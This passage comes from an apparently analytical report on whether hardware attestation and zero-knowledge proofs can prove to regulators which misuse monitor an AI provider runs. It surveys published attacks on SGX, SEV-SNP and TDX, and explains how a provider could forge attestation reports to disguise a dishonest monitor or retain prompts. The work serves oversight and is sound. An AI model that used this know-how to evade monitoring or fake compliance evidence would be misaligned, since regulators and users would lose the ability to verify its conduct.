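Proving a small monitor's verdicts might be manageable if the provider has to prove only a sample of them. Llama Guard 3 took 421 milliseconds per check on an ordinary server in the test described earlier. A proof would take about seven minutes if it is 1,000 times slower than the check, and about 70 minutes if it is 10,000 times slower, which is too long for a user waiting for an answer. But a regulator who picked 300 conversations at random could have all the proofs after 35 hours of computing at the lower figure, or about 15 days at the higher one. The provider could also divide the work among several machines. This assumes that the proof fits in memory, which may be difficult.

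To produce the proofs, the provider would have to read the sampled conversations and keep them until the proofs were finished. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore a poor substitute for a TEE for a customer who wants to keep text from the provider. They are more promising for a regulator who wants to know, without relying on Intel or AMD, whether the declared monitor produced a verdict.

Rival states have the hardest problem. Gloria Z thinks it is likely unacceptable for them to rely only on hardware makers from one country, since that country's government could pressure the makers or arrange a secret backdoor. More signatures from American companies would do little to reassure China, and the United States would object to a Chinese chip for the same reason. In the long run, both sides could inspect an open design, watch the factory and test random samples of the chips. Until that is possible,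 they would do better with an arrangement like Cankaya's sealed room, where each side brings computers it trusts and neither has to accept the other's signature.

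## Attacks on SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, and which claims they defeat

Even when a chip's maker is honest and the maker's keys are safe, the chip can sign a false report if the machine's operator knows a way around its protections. Researchers have published many such attacks, mostly to show how a cloud company could steal data from a customer who rents a protected virtual machine.

With a misuse monitor, the provider has a different reason to attack, because it offers the attestation report as evidence of its own conduct. It may also control the machine that produces the report. A provider that wanted to log every prompt, or to exempt a favored client, could run any software it liked and use a flaw in the chip to put the approved monitor's hash in the report. A cloud customer might notice something odd about its own virtual machine, but here the provider runs both the host and the software inside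 the protected machine, so there is no separate customer inside to report the attack.

### Reading memory and forging reports

Some attacks only let the host read protected memory. The attestation report is still true, since the approved monitor did load and check the exchange. But the provider can copy the prompt while the monitor reads it. This defeats the retention claim, which depends on the chip not leaking what the program reads.

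Forging a report does far more damage. The outsider no longer knows what software ran, so it doesn't matter how carefully an auditor read the approved monitor's code, or how little that code could store or send out. The claims about identity, execution, scope and retention all fail. The coverage claim also fails if a regulator was relying on the reports to show that every machine ran the monitor.

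Other attacks let the host change protected memory after launch. The identity claim still holds because the machine loaded the approved monitor. But the provider could then raise the monitor's flagging threshold in memory without changing the measurement. The outsider would be wrong about how the monitor treated the exchange, so the execution and scope claims would fail.

A host that can read protected memory can also forge records if it finds a signing key there. A wrapper that signs each answer, like the one described earlier, keeps its key in that memory. Someone who copied the key could sign records of checks that never happened, even though the hardware's own report was genuine.

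How much these attacks matter depends on what the provider controls. A provider that owns its data center can replace the host's software, change its start-up firmware and open the servers. One that rents whole servers may control the hypervisor but cannot open the servers. One that rents virtual machines controls neither the hypervisor nor the hardware, and would need the cloud company's help. The need for brief physical access is no obstacle to a company attacking its own servers, although news reports often treat it as one for attackers.

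### Attacks through the host's software

Foreshadow, disclosed in 2018, let software on an Intel machine read memory that SGX was supposed to protect. Researchers used it to extract the key that signed the machine's attestation reports, so they could forge those reports. Plundervolt, disclosed in 2019, let someone who controlled the host cause errors in an SGX program's calculations and use them to recover its encryption keys. Intel responded to both attacks by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor.

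Confidential virtual machines have similar problems. *CacheWarp* (2024) showed that a malicious host could interfere with memory writes inside machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP and its predecessor, SEV-ES. AMD released a microcode update for SEV-SNP processors. Researchers at the German institute CISPA later used an attack called StackWarp to reconstruct a private key, get past a password check and run their own code in the protected machine's kernel. SecurityWeek considers real attacks of this kind unlikely because they typically require privileged control of the host, but a provider that runs its own servers already has that control.

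**Forged reports on AMD processors.** Since October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have published a series of attacks that interfere with SEV-SNP while the processor is setting up its protections. The first, *RMPocalypse* (2025) by Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde, requires control of the hypervisor and affects every AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. Schlüter and Shinde forged attestation values, switched protected machines into debug mode, and read and changed the machines' memory, succeeding 100 percent of the time. AMD has released fixes, according to The Hacker News (2025).

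In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged reports again and also gained full access to a protected machine's memory. The attack requires control of the start-up firmware as well as the hypervisor, but no physical access. They told AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes, dated between November 26 and December 15, 2025, for the company's main server processors. AMD published the flaw on April 14, 2026.

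AMD gave Fabricked a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The score is that low partly because the attacker needs high privilege on the machine. Lowering the score for that reason makes sense for most flaws, but a provider attacking its own server already has that privilege. The score also counts no loss of confidentiality, although the paper reports that the attack can read any of the victim's memory.

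The most recent attack in the series is Mior, made public in November 2026. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and an add-on device in the server. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one, which is what a provider would want to do if it were hiding a dishonest monitor behind an approved hash.

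The team tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but considers the two previous generations potentially affected. Both tests worked with AMD's optional ciphertext hiding feature turned on. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of protected memory. Mior is separate from Fabricked, so the Fabricked fix does not stop it.

AMD's fix for Mior comes in two parts. The company lists SEV firmware dated August 12, and it planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server maker. Some machines will probably still lack the complete fix well into 2027.

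A provider that wanted to forge reports would keep the old firmware, so a patch protects outsiders only if their software refuses reports from unpatched machines. AMD makes this possible for Fabricked by publishing the lowest version number that the software should accept on each line of processors. On the EPYC 7003 line, the software must also check a separate bit in the report. A provider running old firmware cannot claim a newer version, because the attestation keys change with each update.

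**Reading data on AMD and Intel.** *SKYFALL* describes the other attack disclosed in November, which reads data but does not forge reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google showed that someone who controls the hypervisor can recover values from inside a protected AMD virtual machine, including a disk-encryption key in one test. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed, but say a real attacker would not need to. AMD lists microcode dated August 12 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November. If a monitor compares a month of encrypted conversations, an attacker who steals the disk key could read the whole month.

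Intel TDX has a better public record against attacks by the host's software. Known attacks include TDXdown, the 2024 attack mentioned earlier, and TDXRay, from researchers at the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google. TDXRay lets a malicious host infer sensitive data from side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the protected machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. That helps a customer protecting its own program, but a monitor is written by the provider, so an auditor would have to check that the provider had followed the guidance.

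TDX has also had more direct flaws. Google's cloud security team and Intel spent five months in 2025 examining two of its advanced features with manual review, custom tools and AI models. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* (2026). In August 2026, Intel (2026) published an advisory about further flaws in the TDX module, rated high severity, and released firmware updates for them.

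The difference between the two companies may reflect researchers' access as much as the chips themselves. Schlüter and colleagues considered looking for the Fabricked flaw on both, but gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published more documentation and some of its source code, which made its chips easier to study. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume that Intel's chips are free of such flaws just because nobody has published one.

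### Attacks on the hardware itself

A server's memory sits on modules that anyone with physical access to the machine can remove. In the attacks below, the attacker tampers with those modules or puts a small device called an interposer between them and the processor. The attacker usually also controls the host's software.

AMD treated the first of these, BadRAM, as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two firmware updates, released in August and October 2024, for one family of its processors, and a server needs both.

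Battering RAM, published in the autumn of 2025, got past the memory check that those updates added. The attack uses a device that costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. It works on SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4, the older generation of server memory. The researchers gained access to protected memory and could also defeat SEV-SNP's attestation. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits members of the team, AMD says that the attack is outside its published threat model and that it plans no fix this time.

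WireTap, released at the same time, targeted SGX on DDR4 servers. Researchers extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. With the key, they could forge SGX reports that Intel's verification software accepted.

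A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. On Intel, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's checking software gave it the highest trust rating.

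The researchers used this key to forge a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at the highest trust level. Requiring minimum versions does not help a checker detect reports forged with this or any other stolen key.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation. NVIDIA's design treats the confidential virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor, the researchers explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Once they could forge the processor's report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

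They tried this on two applications, one a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection. These tests are the closest published case to a forged AI monitor. Although they didn't involve a monitor, a customer who checked the reports would have been just as wrong about where its prompts were going.

On the AMD processor, the researchers extracted signing keys from standard encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine, with ciphertext hiding turned on. This breaks confidentiality and shows that an attacker can take the kind of key a monitor might use to sign its records. The hardware reports they forged imitated Intel machines.

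Neither AMD nor Intel plans to stop the attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as using the affected memory, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Intel has told the researchers that microcode cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

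*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) interferes with DDR5 memory traffic, which earlier attacks had only observed. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to install a device that costs less than $200. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. It works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX.

The researchers demonstrated the most on TDX. They read a victim machine's memory by switching it into debug mode, then restored its original state so it showed no sign of tampering. They also started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one, so the chip signed a valid report for a machine that could have contained any software.

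TDX has two memory-protection modes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory only in the default mode. The optional, stronger mode prevents an attacker from tampering with somebody else's virtual machine, but the attacker can still forge the measurement of a machine it started itself. The stronger mode therefore helps a bank that rents a virtual machine and wants to protect it from the cloud company. It does little for a bank that wants to know which monitor its AI provider is running, because the provider starts the monitor's machine and so could forge its measurement.

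### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

A threat model defines which attackers a product should withstand. In AMD's model for SEV-SNP, the hypervisor and the start-up firmware are untrusted, so AMD accepted Fabricked and Mior as flaws in its product. The hardware, the microcode and AMD's own security firmware are trusted, and the model does not cover attackers who physically tamper with the server. Intel takes a similar position.

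The exclusion follows from a choice about performance. According to Chuang and colleagues, SGX on personal computers used stronger memory encryption but could protect at most 512 megabytes. Servers needed about a terabyte, roughly 2,000 times as much. To protect that much memory, the makers gave up two safeguards. The same data in the same place now always produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can see when data repeats. The processor also can't check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest version. Restoring both safeguards for a terabyte of memory without a large loss of speed is still a research problem.

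The makers leave the rest to the data center, which is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. The Ritual author describes Google's sites as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger with an interposer would struggle to reach a server, and an employee would need accomplices and luck. The author concludes that relying on this kind of security is currently the most practical option.

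Researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the data center's operator. Schneier says physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, people who might have such access include technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the server in transit, and officials with legal authority to demand it. Chuang and colleagues see a gap between the chipmakers' threat model, which relies on the operator for physical security, and the many products that use the same chips to avoid trusting the operator.

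Schneier's remark is slightly unfair to the chip makers, since AMD had published its exclusion long before these attacks, but it fairly describes what many buyers believed they were getting. The exclusion is a bigger problem for a misuse monitor than either side suggests, because if the provider owns the data center, the chip makers have left physical security to the one party with a reason to forge the report.

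*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests, among other options, that an independent party certify where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. If the provider owns the data center, these checks need a regulator to approve the site and the processors, as do the ownership statements described earlier.

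Such a regulator's inspector might find an interposer still attached to a server, but someone who has stolen a signing key can remove the equipment and leave nothing to find. Inspecting a server that the provider has owned for a year would therefore prove little about whether its key had been stolen. Intel's planned system of ownership statements would partly address this, because resetting the machine would give it a new identity and invalidate statements about the old one. An inspector could watch the reset and make sure that the server stays guarded from then on.

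A regulator could also check whether any one chip's key was used to attest an implausible number of answers. By the estimate used earlier, a server with eight GPUs produces about 1.4 million answers a day. If one chip's key were used to attest 14 million answers in a day, that would be ten times the estimated output of one server, and the regulator would have good reason to ask the provider for an explanation. This check would catch a provider that used one stolen key to cover its whole fleet, but not one that used the key for a single server and a single client.

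### How far an outsider can rely on the chips

In the table, "all" means identity, execution, scope and retention, plus coverage wherever a regulator relies on reports to establish it.

| Attack | Access needed | Claims defeated | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (SGX, 2018) | Host software | All | Microcode update |
| Plundervolt (SGX, 2019) | Host software | Execution, retention | Microcode update |
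| CacheWarp (SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, 2023) | Hypervisor | Execution, scope, retention | Microcode update for SEV-SNP |
| RMPocalypse (SEV-SNP, 2025) | Hypervisor | All | Fixes released |
| Fabricked (SEV-SNP, 2026) | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | All | Fixes for main server lines released by December 2025 |
| Mior (SEV-SNP, 2026) | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and an add-on device | All | SEV firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
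| Skyfall (SEV-SNP, 2026) | Hypervisor | Retention | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| BadRAM (SEV-SNP, 2024) | Memory modules and host software | All | Firmware updates released |
| Battering RAM (SGX and SEV-SNP, 2025) | Brief physical access and host software | Retention on SGX, all on SEV-SNP | None planned by AMD, out of scope for Intel |
| WireTap (SGX, 2025) | Physical access and host software | All | Out of scope for Intel |
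| TEE.fail (SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, 2025) | Physical access and host software | All on Intel, at least retention on AMD | Out of scope for both, no fix for existing chips |
| DDRop (SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, 2026) | One brief visit and host software | All on TDX | Both companies notified, and both exclude physical attacks |

Several facts favor the chips. Their makers have fixed, or begun to fix, the flaws behind every host-software attack in the table, and fixes for Fabricked were available months before its public disclosure. The review by Google and Intel shows that companies with a commercial interest in the technology are trying to find flaws before outsiders do. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

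Forging attestation also has to be deliberate. Without attestation, a provider can keep more data than it declared by changing a setting, and might even do so by accident. To do the same under attestation, someone at the company has to exploit a known flaw, keep the exploit working through updates and hide it from colleagues. The Ritual author argues that hardware attacks in guarded data centers are hard to carry out without leaving traces or prompting someone to report them. A provider caught doing this could hardly call it a mistake, which would strongly deter many companies.

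The lack of known attacks on misuse monitors in TEEs is weaker evidence of security than it appears. Few monitors run in TEEs yet, so attackers have had few reports to forge. A successful forgery also passes the outsider's check, which is usually all the outsider sees. Someone who accepts a false report may therefore never find out, whereas victims of data theft sometimes find their documents for sale.

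Researchers also keep finding flaws. Five of the attacks in the table, all published within two years, can forge or defeat SEV-SNP attestation. *Mior* (2026) is one of four related attacks on the internal connections of AMD's processors, including Fabricked and the attack described in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026). According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, AMD designed these connections when the hypervisor and start-up firmware were trusted, and both can still configure the connections even though SEV-SNP now treats them as hostile. The researchers say the configuration is too complicated to test exhaustively or verify mathematically at full scale, so more flaws of this kind seem likely.

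Each new flaw also casts doubt on old reports. AMD launched its EPYC 9005 processors in October 2024 and released a fix for Fabricked on them in November 2025. For about 13 months, anyone who had found the flaw could have forged reports on those chips, and outsiders could not insist on a fixed version because there was none. A provider's engineers know their own servers well and might find such a flaw before anyone publishes it. A regulator could no longer rely on the signed records from that period, just as if a key had been stolen.

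The evidence supports relying on attestation to catch carelessness, a rogue employee without special access, or a quiet policy change that nobody would commit fraud to hide. It also supports relying on attestation fairly strongly when the provider rents virtual machines from an independent cloud company, because most of these attacks would then need that company's help. The customer's software should still reject old firmware, and the customer's connection has to end at the machine that produced the attestation report.

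It does not support relying on attestation alone when the provider owns the building and has a strong reason to cheat. In that case, a regulator could require the monitor to run on a few servers in someone else's data center, which is feasible if the monitor is small enough for one GPU. The provider could keep its main model on its own machines, but the retention claim would still be unsupported.
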